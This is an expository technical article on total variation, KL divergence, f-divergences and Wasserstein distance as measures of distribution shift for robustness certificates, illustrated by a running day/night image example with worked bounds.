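# Total variation, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance as measures of distribution shift

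## What a robustness claim says about changed data

Total variation, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Wasserstein distance measure how much two probability distributions differ. In machine learning, they are used to measure *distribution shift*, the difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Researchers use these measures to guarantee that if the data change by no more than a certain amount, the model's performance will fall by no more than another amount. How strong such a guarantee is depends on which measure is used for the change in the data.

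In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that many hospitals use to spot sepsis early, after nurses reported that there were too many alerts. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks before. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a changed mix of patients as one possible cause of the excess alerts.

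### Distributions, support and loss

A model f takes an input x, such as an image, and predicts a label y, such as "pedestrian". P is the distribution of pairs (x, y) in training or testing, and Q is their distribution in deployment. The *support* of a distribution is the region of input space where its probability lies. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it exactly as the set of points for which every surrounding open region has positive probability. If a photographer works only by day, night images lie outside the support of the collection, so no test on that collection can measure how well a model works at night.

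A *loss* ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad a prediction is, and the expected loss under P, written E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is its average over pairs drawn from P. The simplest loss is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution p(x, y) factors as either p(x)·p(y|x) or p(y)·p(x|y). Each standard kind of shift changes one factor of a product and keeps the other fixed.

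In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change, so p(x) becomes q(x), but the rule linking inputs to labels, p(y|x), stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The pixels are very different after dark, but a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27% lower pedestrian crash rates than cars without it, but there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Weak sensors could explain that result as easily as a shortage of night images in training, so it illustrates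 the danger of poor performance at night but doesn't establish that covariate shift is the cause.

A *label shift* changes how common each label is, p(y), but not how inputs are distributed within each label, p(x|y). Disease is the usual example, because the prevalence of an illness can rise or fall while its symptoms stay the same. In *Systematic benchmark of reduced-lead configurations for 12-lead ECG reconstruction*, heart attacks account for 25.1% of one collection of electrocardiograms and 4.3% of another, and a model calibrated to the first will predict too many in the second. Suppose a model catches 90% of heart attacks and correctly rules them out for 90% of other patients. Its accuracy is 90% in both collections, but about 75% of its heart attack predictions are right in the first and only about 29% in the second.

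In a *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but their labels change, so p(y|x) is different. *Estimated Change in Prevalence of Hypertension in Nepal* reports that US cardiology bodies lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 mm Hg in November 2017. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults* cites an estimate by Paul Muntner and colleagues that, on the same national survey data, the change raised the share of US adults with hypertension from 31.9% to 45.6%. The blood pressure readings were the same, but a program that applied the old definition perfectly would now be wrong about roughly one adult in seven.

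Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to repair. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that sorts users' requests by intent and answers only when it is confident enough. Its default target is 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the requests it answers are answered correctly. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the traffic, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the data to the new mix raised it to 93.5%, although the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. The researchers then introduced concept shift by changing the outcomes but not the inputs, which left nothing to reweight. At a severity of 5%, fresh labels restored precision, but the system answered about half as many requests. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

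The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case: from tomorrow, every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect the change by looking at the pictures, and a perfect classifier would now get every label wrong. No guarantee is possible without some assumption about how Q relates to P. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes covariate shift. Without that assumption, its bound would need an extra term that unlabelled data from Q cannot determine.

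The assumption is also harder to check than it looks. Chen and Xia point out that the usual measure of concept shift averages the difference between the old and new labelling rules over inputs from one of the two distributions. The old rule can take any value on inputs to which P assigns no probability, so the average can too. For example, if a model was trained only on daytime data, we cannot tell from that data whether the labelling rule stayed the same at night.

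Real shifts also tend to combine different kinds of shift. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory, where the patients were also younger. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies shifts that combine covariate shift and label shift, and notes that critics consider assuming only one of the two too narrow for common tasks.

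### The general form of the claim

Someone who does not know which kind of shift is coming can limit its size instead. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, state such a guarantee in general form:

for every Q with D(P, Q) ≤ ρ:  E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] ≤ C(ρ)

Here D is a measure of the difference between distributions and ρ is a radius. The distributions Q that meet the condition form the *uncertainty set*, also called a ball around P. C(ρ) must be at least as large as the worst expected loss in that ball (or the limit the loss approaches, if no Q attains it). A proof of this is a *certificate*. The largest value the loss can take is always a valid choice of C(ρ), but a bound like "the error rate is at most 100%" is *vacuous* because it excludes nothing.

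*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a seller should hold when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance turned out to be too broad, since very different distributions can share both. In the 2010s researchers began to use neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, whose radius can be shrunk until only the reference is left.

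Safety engineers instead list the conditions in which a system may operate, such as levels of rain and maximum wind speed. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims hold only under those conditions. A radius replaces the list with a single number, which is convenient but does not by itself show which conditions are included.

To interpret a claim of this form, a reader needs to know the measure D, the radius ρ, the loss, and the proof's assumptions about the model.

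A designer can choose the radius or estimate it from data. If it is estimated, Gokavarapu and colleagues ask for a stated level of confidence. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), most existing generalization bounds for training over such balls need the radius to shrink towards zero as the sample grows. A ball that shrinks this way protects against having too few samples from P, but not against a shift from sunny roads to unlit ones, which remains however many daytime photographs one collects.

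A bound on one loss does not necessarily apply to another. In the heart-attack example, a guarantee about accuracy would have held exactly, even though the share of alarms that were correct fell from three quarters to less than a third.

Finally, each choice of D brings its own assumptions about the model. Weber and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities. They need only a loss with a known upper bound, so the model can be a black box. The Wasserstein certificates they compare against require a limit on how sharply the model's output, or its gradient, can change. Gokavarapu and colleagues, who work with Wasserstein distance, describe their assumptions as something they must accept to get a certificate.

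A ball also includes every kind of shift within its radius. If an engineer expects only a label shift but uses a general certificate, the bound also covers every other shift of the same size, and Weber and colleagues note that it will be more pessimistic than the engineer needs. The guarantee is still true, but it can be far from the real loss.

A claim that a model "tolerates shifts up to ρ = 1" is incomplete unless it names the distance and, for Wasserstein distance, the units. Total variation never exceeds 1, so a total variation ball of radius 1 contains every distribution, including one that swaps the labels of cats and dogs, and the only bound that holds for every model is vacuous. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a KL ball of radius 1 excludes many distributions. A Wasserstein radius has units because it limits how far probability moves on average. Relabeling a darkness scale from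 0–10 to 0–100 turns a radius of 1 into a radius of 10, although no image has changed.

### Guarantees for single inputs

Much of the work on certified robustness assumes an adversary who can alter every input, with the same limit ε on the size of each change. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which a classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if changes of size ε or less can cause a wrong label for at most a fraction δ of the inputs.

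A limit on the average change is looser than a limit on the change to each input. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, argue that lighting and weather do not alter every picture by the same amount, and that an attacker does not have to either, so they bound the average change over the whole distribution. Take 100 images and a budget of 0.1. Under the per-input rule, each image can move by up to 0.1. The average rule allows this too, but it also allows one image to move by 10 while the other 99 stay unchanged. For the same budget, a guarantee under the average rule therefore covers more cases. However, it guarantees only accuracy over the whole distribution, whereas a per-input certificate guarantees that the prediction on a particular image will stay the same under any change up to ε.

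*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) points out that the condition on distributions becomes the per-input condition if we measure a shift by the largest distance any input moves, rather than the average distance.

### A running example: day and night images

To compare the measures numerically, suppose each image has a position on a line according to how dark it is, with day images at 0 and night images at 10. Under P, 90% of images are day images and 10% are night images. A model is right on 95% of day images and 55% of night images, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%.

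Shift A changes the mix to half day and half night images. Shift B keeps the original mix but makes every image darker by 0.1.

| | Where the images lie | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original P | 90% at 0, 10% at 10 | 91% |
| After shift A | 50% at 0, 50% at 10 | 75% |
| After shift B | 90% at 0.1, 10% at 10.1 | not fixed by the figures above |

Shift A is a covariate shift, and its effect follows from simple arithmetic. If a share q of the images comes from the night, accuracy is 95% minus 40 points times q, which gives 75% at q = 0.5. Anyone who knows q can do without a certificate. The certificate is for the developer who does not know q, or who cannot be sure that the change is only a new mix of the old images. (The line simplifies things here, since it treats all day images as one point. A real Q could also favour the particular day images that the model gets wrong.)

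The accuracy under shift B can't be calculated from the 95% and 55%, because those are accuracies at 0 and 10, and nobody has tested the model at 0.1 or 10.1. The move is a hundredth of the gap between day and night, so accuracy should stay near 91% if we assume that the model is not sensitive to such small changes. That assumption can fail, since models often lose a good deal of performance under minor changes that do not trouble a person, as Kumar and colleagues note. Each image keeps its label as it moves, which is how Kumar and colleagues define a covariate shift. The textbook definition is slightly different because it requires the labelling rule at each spot to stay the same, and that rule changes if a cat picture moves to a spot where a dog picture used to be.

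Either shift could be called the larger one, and choosing a measure of distance means choosing between those answers. Shift A lowers the model's accuracy by 16 points, but it introduces no kind of image that P lacked. Shift B changes every image and leaves P and Q with no darkness value in common, though a person would struggle to see the difference. A per-input guarantee with a budget of 0.1 would cover B but not A, because A would require some day images to become night images, a move of 10.

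## Total variation and KL divergence

Total variation and KL divergence both rank shift B, the slight darkening of every image, above shift A. Both give shift B their maximum value, which is 1 for total variation and infinity for KL divergence. This is because both measures depend only on how probable each input is under P and under Q, and after shift B the two distributions have no inputs in common.

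### Total variation

An *event* is a set of possible inputs, such as "the image is a night image", and P(A) is the probability that an input from P falls in the event A. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|

"Sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest value. In shift A, the probability of a night image rises from 0.1 to 0.5. No event's probability changes by more, so TV = 0.4.

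Nobody has to search through every event to find this number. If P and Q have densities p and q, then, as Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, point out, the set where one density exceeds the other attains the maximum. Take A to be the set where q is larger than p. Adding points where q is smaller would reduce Q(A) − P(A), and so would leaving out points where q is larger. Both densities integrate to 1, so whatever Q gains on A it loses elsewhere, and the area between the two curves is twice the gain:

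TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

For shift A this is half of 0.4 + 0.4, which is 0.4 again.

Total variation is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. If the data drift by 0.1 in spring and another 0.1 in summer, the final distribution is at most 0.2 from the original.

TV also determines how well someone can guess whether a single image came from P or Q. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, show that the two error probabilities, one for each source, add up to at least 1 − TV. The best rule reaches this minimum, so it makes no errors when TV is 1. In shift A, the best rule is to guess Q for every night image and P for every day image. It is wrong for 10% of images from P and 50% of images from Q, so the error probabilities add up to 0.6.

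### The change in any bounded score

Let s be a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, whose mean is the accuracy. Then

|E_Q[s] − E_P[s]| ≤ TV(P, Q)

This holds because the change in the mean is the integral of s(x)·(q(x) − p(x)). On the set A where q exceeds p, the integrand is at most q − p, because s is at most 1. Everywhere else it is zero or negative, because s is at least 0. The mean therefore cannot rise by more than Q(A) − P(A), which is TV. The same argument applied to 1 − s shows that the mean cannot fall by more than TV.

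Kuhn and colleagues prove that TV equals the largest change in the mean over all scores between 0 and 1, so no smaller bound could hold for every model. The mean of a score that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere rises by exactly TV. The mean can also fall by that much. In shift A, a model that is right on every day image and wrong on every night image drops from 90% to 50% accuracy, and this 40-point drop equals TV.

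The proof assumes only that the model's score is bounded. The model can be a neural network, a lookup table or a coin toss, and its output can change sharply between neighbouring images.

The bound is loose for the day and night model, whose accuracy is 91% under P. It guarantees at least 51% accuracy after any shift with a TV of 0.4, but the model's actual accuracy after shift A is 75%. The bound must allow for a model that gets every day image right and every night image wrong, but this model scores 95% on day images and 55% on night images. For a score between a and b, the same proof gives a bound of (b − a)·TV. If we use the average scores of 0.55 and 0.95 as the limits, the bound is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which equals the actual fall of 16 points. But a developer can use those limits only if they know that Q contains no kind of image on which the model scores below 55%.

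Accuracy depends on labels as well as inputs, so the TV in this bound is strictly the one between distributions of pairs (x, y). If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped on every image in a set of cats and dogs, the TV between the input distributions is 0, but the TV between the pair distributions is 1. Under covariate shift the two distances are equal. Polyanskiy and Wu prove this for every f-divergence, a family that includes TV.

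### KL divergence

*KL divergence* is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ) dx

In shift A, a night image is five times as probable under Q as under P, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. A day image is only five ninths as probable, and the logarithm of that is −0.59. Under Q each kind makes up half of the images, so KL(Q‖P) = 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 ≈ 0.51. (With logarithms to base 2 it would be 0.74, so a KL radius also needs a stated base. Natural logarithms are the usual choice in this field.)

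KL divergence adds up over independent draws. Between Q and P, it is 5.1 for ten independent images, ten times its value for one image. TV cannot add up this way because it never exceeds 1.

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence. With the same two outcomes, day and night, KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The difference grows when one outcome is rare under P. Suppose only 1% of the original images were taken at night and Q is still half and half. Then KL(Q‖P) is 1.61 and KL(P‖Q) is 0.64. If P has no night images, KL(Q‖P) is infinite but KL(P‖Q) is only 0.69, and TV rises only from 0.49 to 0.50.

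### The f-divergence family

TV and KL divergence are both *f-divergences*. To build one, choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average f of the density ratio r = q/p over inputs from P:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f( q(X) / p(X) ) ]

This form assumes that P has nonzero density at every input Q can produce. The general definition adds a term for inputs where P's density is zero. If P and Q are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. The choice of f determines how heavily large and small ratios count.

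| Measure | f(r) | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ · abs(r − 1) | 0.40 | 1 |
| KL(Q‖P) | r log r | 0.51 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | (r − 1)² | 1.78 | infinite |
| Squared Hellinger | ½ (1 − √r)² | 0.11 | 1 |

Chi-squared divergence squares the ratio, so it is the most sensitive of the four to inputs that are rare under P and common under Q. In shift A, night images contribute 1.6 of the total chi-squared divergence of 1.78, but only half of the TV.

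The Hellinger distance is the square root of the last measure in the table:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx )

The Hellinger distance H is about 0.32 for shift A. This is the form Weber and colleagues use for their certificates, with a factor of ½ in H² that keeps H between 0 and 1. Polyanskiy and Wu leave out the ½, so their squared distance runs from 0 to 2, and a radius of 0.5 on Weber and colleagues' scale is about 0.71 on theirs. Devroye and colleagues give the bounds H² ≤ TV ≤ H√(2 − H²), so TV for shift A lies between 0.11 and 0.45.

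### Inputs that P never produces

Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Otherwise, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because the ratio q/p divides a positive number by zero on some event.

A small TV does not limit KL divergence. Suppose P contains no fog, and under Q one image in 10,000 is foggy while the rest follow P. Then TV is 0.0001, and no model's accuracy can change by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. But KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because Q gives positive probability to foggy images and P gives them none.

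This greatly affects what a certificate covers. The uncertainty set KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ contains only reweightings of what P already had, so it excludes any distribution with fog, however large ρ is. Kuhn and colleagues describe a second set, KL(P‖Q) ≤ ρ, which reverses the order. This set does admit fog, since KL(P‖Q) is only about 0.0001 in this example, but it excludes any Q from which some part of P has vanished. If a car stops driving at night, for example, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, although KL(Q‖P) is only 0.11. "A KL ball of radius 0.1" could mean either set, so its coverage is unclear unless the order is given.

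A total variation ball allows both changes, as long as they move a small enough share of the probability. Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted version that keeps only distributions absolutely continuous with respect to the reference. This version again excludes the fog, because the reference gives it zero probability.

TV reaches 1 when Q puts all its probability where P has none, because the region A where Q lies has Q(A) = 1 and P(A) = 0. Polyanskiy and Wu show that an f-divergence between two such distributions equals f(0) plus the slope that f approaches for very large ratios. This sum is ½ + ½ for total variation and 0 + ∞ for KL divergence. Neither term depends on P or Q, so an f-divergence gives the same value to every pair of distributions that don't overlap.

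Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, illustrate this with two parallel line segments. P is uniform on a vertical segment in the plane, and Q is P shifted sideways by θ. For any nonzero θ, TV is 1 and KL divergence is infinite in both directions. These values don't change as θ shrinks, but both drop to zero when the segments coincide. The paper is about training image generators, where this problem arises in practice. If realistic images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, the generator's sheet and the real one will probably have almost no overlap, and neither measure can show whether training is bringing them closer.

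TV can equal 1 and KL divergence can be infinite even when the supports overlap. The lecture notes *Mathematical Prerequisites* compare a distribution that always produces 0 with a standard Gaussian. Zero is in the Gaussian's support, but the Gaussian has zero probability of producing exactly 0, so TV is 1 and the KL divergence of the first from the second is infinite.

### From KL divergence to total variation

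A small KL divergence does guarantee a small TV. The standard result is *Pinsker's inequality*:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(Q‖P) / 2 )

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof that 2 TV(P, Q)² ≤ KL(Q‖P). When there are only two outcomes, and the first has probability a under Q and b under P, calculus shows that 2(a − b)² is at most the KL divergence. The general case reduces to this one by recording only whether an event A happened, because discarding the other details cannot increase KL divergence. So 2(Q(A) − P(A))² ≤ KL(Q‖P) for every event A, including the one that attains the TV.

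For shift A, Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ 0.51, while the true value is 0.4. TV is symmetric, so we can also use KL(P‖Q), which gives a tighter bound of 0.43.

Once KL divergence exceeds 2, the right-hand side is larger than 1 and the inequality is vacuous. The *Bretagnolle–Huber bound* avoids this:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL(Q‖P)) )

The right-hand side of the bound TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)) stays below 1 for every finite KL divergence. One of the proofs in Canonne's note uses the Hellinger distance, H. The integral of the larger of p and q is 1 + TV, and the integral of the smaller is 1 − TV. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that their product, 1 − TV², is at least the square of ∫√(pq), which is (1 − H²)². Jensen's inequality then implies that this square is at least e^(−KL). For shift A, 1 − TV² is 0.84, (1 − H²)² is 0.80 and e^(−KL) is 0.60.

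At a KL divergence of 0.1, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.22 on total variation, and Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.31. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), the two bounds cross at a divergence of about 1.594. At 2, Pinsker's bound is 1 and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.93. At 5, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.997. Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound because it is never vacuous and is at most √2 times Pinsker's.

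However, the difference at large divergences matters little for certifying a model. If a model has 91% accuracy and the bound is TV ≤ 0.93, it has no guaranteed accuracy above 0%, so this way of converting KL into an accuracy guarantee fails for that model even before Pinsker's inequality stops giving a TV bound below 1. At a KL radius of 0.1, the score bound guarantees the same model about 69% accuracy.

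### Why distance between inputs drops out

Applying the same function to every image from P and every image from Q cannot increase any f-divergence between them. This is the *data-processing inequality*. If the function is invertible, undoing it cannot increase the divergence either, so the function leaves the divergence unchanged.

Densities also show why smooth invertible maps leave f-divergences unchanged. When such a map stretches a region to twice its size, it halves both p and q there. The ratio q/p stays the same, and an f-divergence depends only on this ratio. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves the result for smooth maps by a change of variables. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) extends it to any invertible map, even a discontinuous one, as long as the map and its inverse preserve the events to which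 we can assign probabilities.

No f-divergence can measure how far apart two inputs are, because an invertible map can change that distance to almost anything without changing the divergence. If we move the night images from 10 to 1,000 on the darkness scale, or to 0.001, shift A will still have a TV of 0.4 and a KL divergence of 0.51. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in the same fixed order, people will no longer recognize a pedestrian, but every f-divergence between P and Q will be unchanged.

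TV can rank a large change as a smaller shift than a slight one. Darkening every image by 0.1 gives a TV of 1, but darkening them all by 10 gives a TV of 0.9, because the day images are now at 10, where P had its night images.

A map that discards information can greatly reduce a divergence. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) gives the absolute value as an example. If one variable is always positive and another always negative, they have no values in common, but they can become identical once we drop the signs. Similarly, if we round the darkness of the day and night images to the nearest whole number, 0.1 becomes 0 and 10.1 becomes 10, and the TV of shift B falls from 1 to 0. A model that first rounds its inputs in this way will therefore have exactly 91% accuracy after shift B, provided that each image keeps its label. This guarantee requires knowing that the model rounds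 its inputs, while the general TV bound required no knowledge of the model.

The same paper shows that discarding information leaves the divergence unchanged if the density ratio depends only on what the map keeps. In shift A the ratio depends only on whether a photograph was taken by day or at night, so we could reduce every photograph to that single bit and still measure a TV of 0.4.

### A small change in 3,072 dimensions

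Shift B is artificial because every image sits exactly on one of two points. Real data are noisier, and noise makes distributions overlap. But in high dimensions, TV can be close to 1 even for distributions with the same support.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Let P be a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, so the coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Q be the same distribution with every mean moved to 0.1. Each coordinate contributes 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the KL divergence, for a total of 3,072 × 0.005 = 15.36.

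Devroye and colleagues give an exact formula for the TV between two Gaussians with the same covariance. In this case, TV is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within d/2 of zero, where d is the straight-line distance between the two means. Here d = 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54, so d/2 ≈ 2.77 and TV is about 0.994.

| Coordinates | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
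| 100 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 | 5.12 | 0.89 |
| 3,072 | 15.36 | 0.994 |

A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation is very hard to detect from one coordinate, but a guesser who sees all 3,072 can average them. The average has a standard deviation of only 0.018, so a shift of 0.1 is more than five standard deviations. Guessing Q whenever the average is above 0.05 is right about 99.7% of the time.

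Pinsker's inequality is useless here because it gives a bound of 2.77, and TV cannot exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is only about one ten-millionth below 1. The bounds from Hellinger distance are tighter and place TV between 0.979 and 0.9998. Such bounds are useful because TV between Gaussians with different covariances has no known closed formula, whereas KL divergence and Hellinger distance do. Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava (2025), in *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians*, give algorithms that efficiently approximate TV to any chosen relative accuracy. Earlier formulas were correct only up to a constant factor.

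Because f-divergences do not change under rescaling, the same numbers apply to an ordinary picture. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value in an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 gives one distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues cite this noise level from earlier work on image generators and call it very high. Brightening the original by 0.01, or about two and a half levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and adding noise in the same way gives another. Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, the two distributions have a TV of 0.994 and a KL divergence of 15.36.

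## Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn P into Q, so it depends on the distances between inputs. As a result, it ranks the two shifts in the opposite order from TV and KL divergence. It is 4 for shift A, which changes the mix of day and night images, and 0.1 for shift B, which darkens every image slightly.

Yao and Zhang (2026), in *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*, trace the idea behind the Wasserstein distance to the French mathematician Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to carry a pile of earth to a building site at the lowest cost. Here P is the pile, Q is the shape the earth should end up in, and the cost of moving a shovelful is the distance it travels. The measure is therefore also called the earth mover's distance.

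### Couplings

A *coupling* of P and Q is a joint distribution γ of pairs (X, Y) in which X follows P and Y follows Q. It describes a plan for transporting probability mass, where the probability of a pair (x, y) under γ is the amount moved from x to y. The total moved out of each x must equal its probability under P, and the total moved into each y must equal its probability under Q.

The *ground distance* d(x, y) is the distance between two individual inputs. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the least average ground distance over all couplings:

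W₁(P, Q) = inf_γ E_γ[ d(X, Y) ]

"Inf" means the smallest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no smallest one. For shift A, every possible coupling fits in one table. Let t be the probability that moves from day to night:

| | To day (0) | To night (10) | Total under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| From day (0) | 0.9 − t | t | 0.9 |
| From night (10) | t − 0.4 | 0.5 − t | 0.1 |
| Total under Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

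No entry can be negative, so t lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Only the entries t and t − 0.4 involve movement, each over a distance of 10, so the average distance is 20t − 4. If we draw X and Y independently, t is 0.45 and the average distance is 5. The average distance is smallest at t = 0.4, where every night image stays in place, so W₁ = 4.

Monge required everything at one point to go to a single destination. His version has no solution for shift A, because all the day images are at 0 and only some of them should move. Yao and Zhang credit Leonid Kantorovich with introducing the modern version, which allows splitting, in 1942.

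For shift B, moving every image by 0.1 gives an average distance moved of 0.1. No plan can have a lower average, because the average distance moved is at least the change in mean darkness, which rises by 0.1.

On a line, there is a formula that avoids the search over couplings. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, give W₁ as the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, where F(t) is the share of images with darkness t or less:

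W₁(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt

In shift A the two functions differ by 0.4 between 0 and 10, so the area is 4. In shift B they differ by 0.9 between 0 and 0.1 and by 0.1 between 10 and 10.1, so the area is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1.

Any coupling gives an upper bound on W₁. If someone alters each image by at most ε, pairing each original with its altered version is a coupling, so W₁ is at most ε. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) uses this argument for adversarial changes and contrasts them with a well-known failure of image classifiers. A model learns to recognize cows mostly from pictures of cows on grass and is then applied to data with many more cows on beaches. Beaches and grass are far apart in pixels, so this shift can make W₁ large. Like shift A, it changes how common each kind of picture is.

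### Averaging and capping the distance moved

W₁ averages the distance moved. For any p ≥ 1, the distance W_p averages its p-th power and then takes the p-th root:

W_p(P, Q) = ( inf_γ E_γ[ d(X, Y)^p ] )^(1/p)

A larger p gives more weight to long moves. W₂ averages squared distances, so moving one image by 10 counts as much as moving 100 images by 1. W∞ is the smallest ε for which some plan moves no probability further than ε, so it depends only on the longest move, not the average.

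To see the difference, consider a third shift, in which the share of night images rises only from 10% to 11%:

| | W₁ | W₂ | W∞ | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift A: night share rises to 50% | 4 | 6.3 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Shift B: every image 0.1 darker | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Night share rises to 11% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |

W₁ is the same whether every daytime image is darkened by a hundredth of the difference between day and night, or one in every hundred is replaced by its night version. W₂ is ten times larger for the second change than for the first, and W∞ is a hundred times larger.

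Panaretos and Zemel note that W_p never decreases as p grows. The W₁ ball therefore contains the W₂ ball of the same radius, so a guarantee over the W₁ ball is stronger. They also give an upper bound on W₂ when no two inputs are more than D apart, W₂² ≤ D·W₁. With D = 10 and a W₁ of 0.1, W₂ can be at most 1. The rise to 11% reaches this bound.

### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

A function f is *L-Lipschitz* if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·d(x, y) for every pair of inputs, so its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that W₁ is the largest change in the mean of any 1-Lipschitz function:

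W₁(P, Q) = sup { |E_Q[f] − E_P[f]| : f is 1-Lipschitz }

For a function with Lipschitz constant L, this becomes a bound:

|E_Q[f] − E_P[f]| ≤ L · W₁(P, Q)

To prove the bound, consider any coupling of X and Y. The difference between the means of f is the average of f(Y) − f(X), and f(Y) − f(X) is never larger than L·d(X, Y). The difference between the means is therefore at most L times the average distance between X and Y, and the smallest such average over all couplings is W₁.

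It is harder to show that some function reaches the bound. In shift A, darkness itself, f(x) = x, reaches it, because this function is 1-Lipschitz and its mean rises from 1 to 5. This also confirms that no transport plan for shift A moves mass an average distance of less than 4. In general, every coupling gives an upper bound on W₁ and every 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound, so if the two bounds are equal, both equal W₁.

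For intuition, let f(x) be the price of earth at x. If the prices at any two places differ by no more than the cost of carrying earth between them, moving the pile can't raise its value by more than the cost of transport.

The day and night model has 95% accuracy at darkness 0 and 55% at darkness 10, an average drop of 4 percentage points per unit. Suppose its accuracy never changes faster than that, so L = 0.04. After shift A, accuracy can fall by at most 0.04 × 4 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points, which is the actual drop. After shift B, it can fall by at most 0.4 points, from 91% to 90.6%. TV is 1 for shift B, so the TV bound allows accuracy to fall to zero.

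However, this result depends on the assumed slope. If the model fails at a darkness of 0.1, L is far larger than 0.04 and the guarantee for shift B no longer holds.

### Total variation as a transport cost

TV is also a Wasserstein distance, for a ground distance that ignores how far apart inputs are. Let d(x, y) be 0 if x = y and 1 otherwise. The cost of a plan is then the probability that X and Y differ, and Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, give the standard result that the least such cost is TV:

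TV(P, Q) = inf_γ Pr_γ(X ≠ Y)

P and Q share 1 − TV of their probability. A transport plan can leave that part where it is, but must move the rest. TV therefore measures how much probability moves, while W₁ multiplies each amount by the distance it travels. In shift A, 0.4 of the probability moves a distance of 10. In shift B, all of it moves a distance of 0.1.

Under this ground distance, a function is 1-Lipschitz if no two of its values differ by more than 1. Every score between 0 and 1 meets that condition, so duality gives the earlier TV bound. In general, the W₁ bound requires a limit on the score's slope rather than its range.

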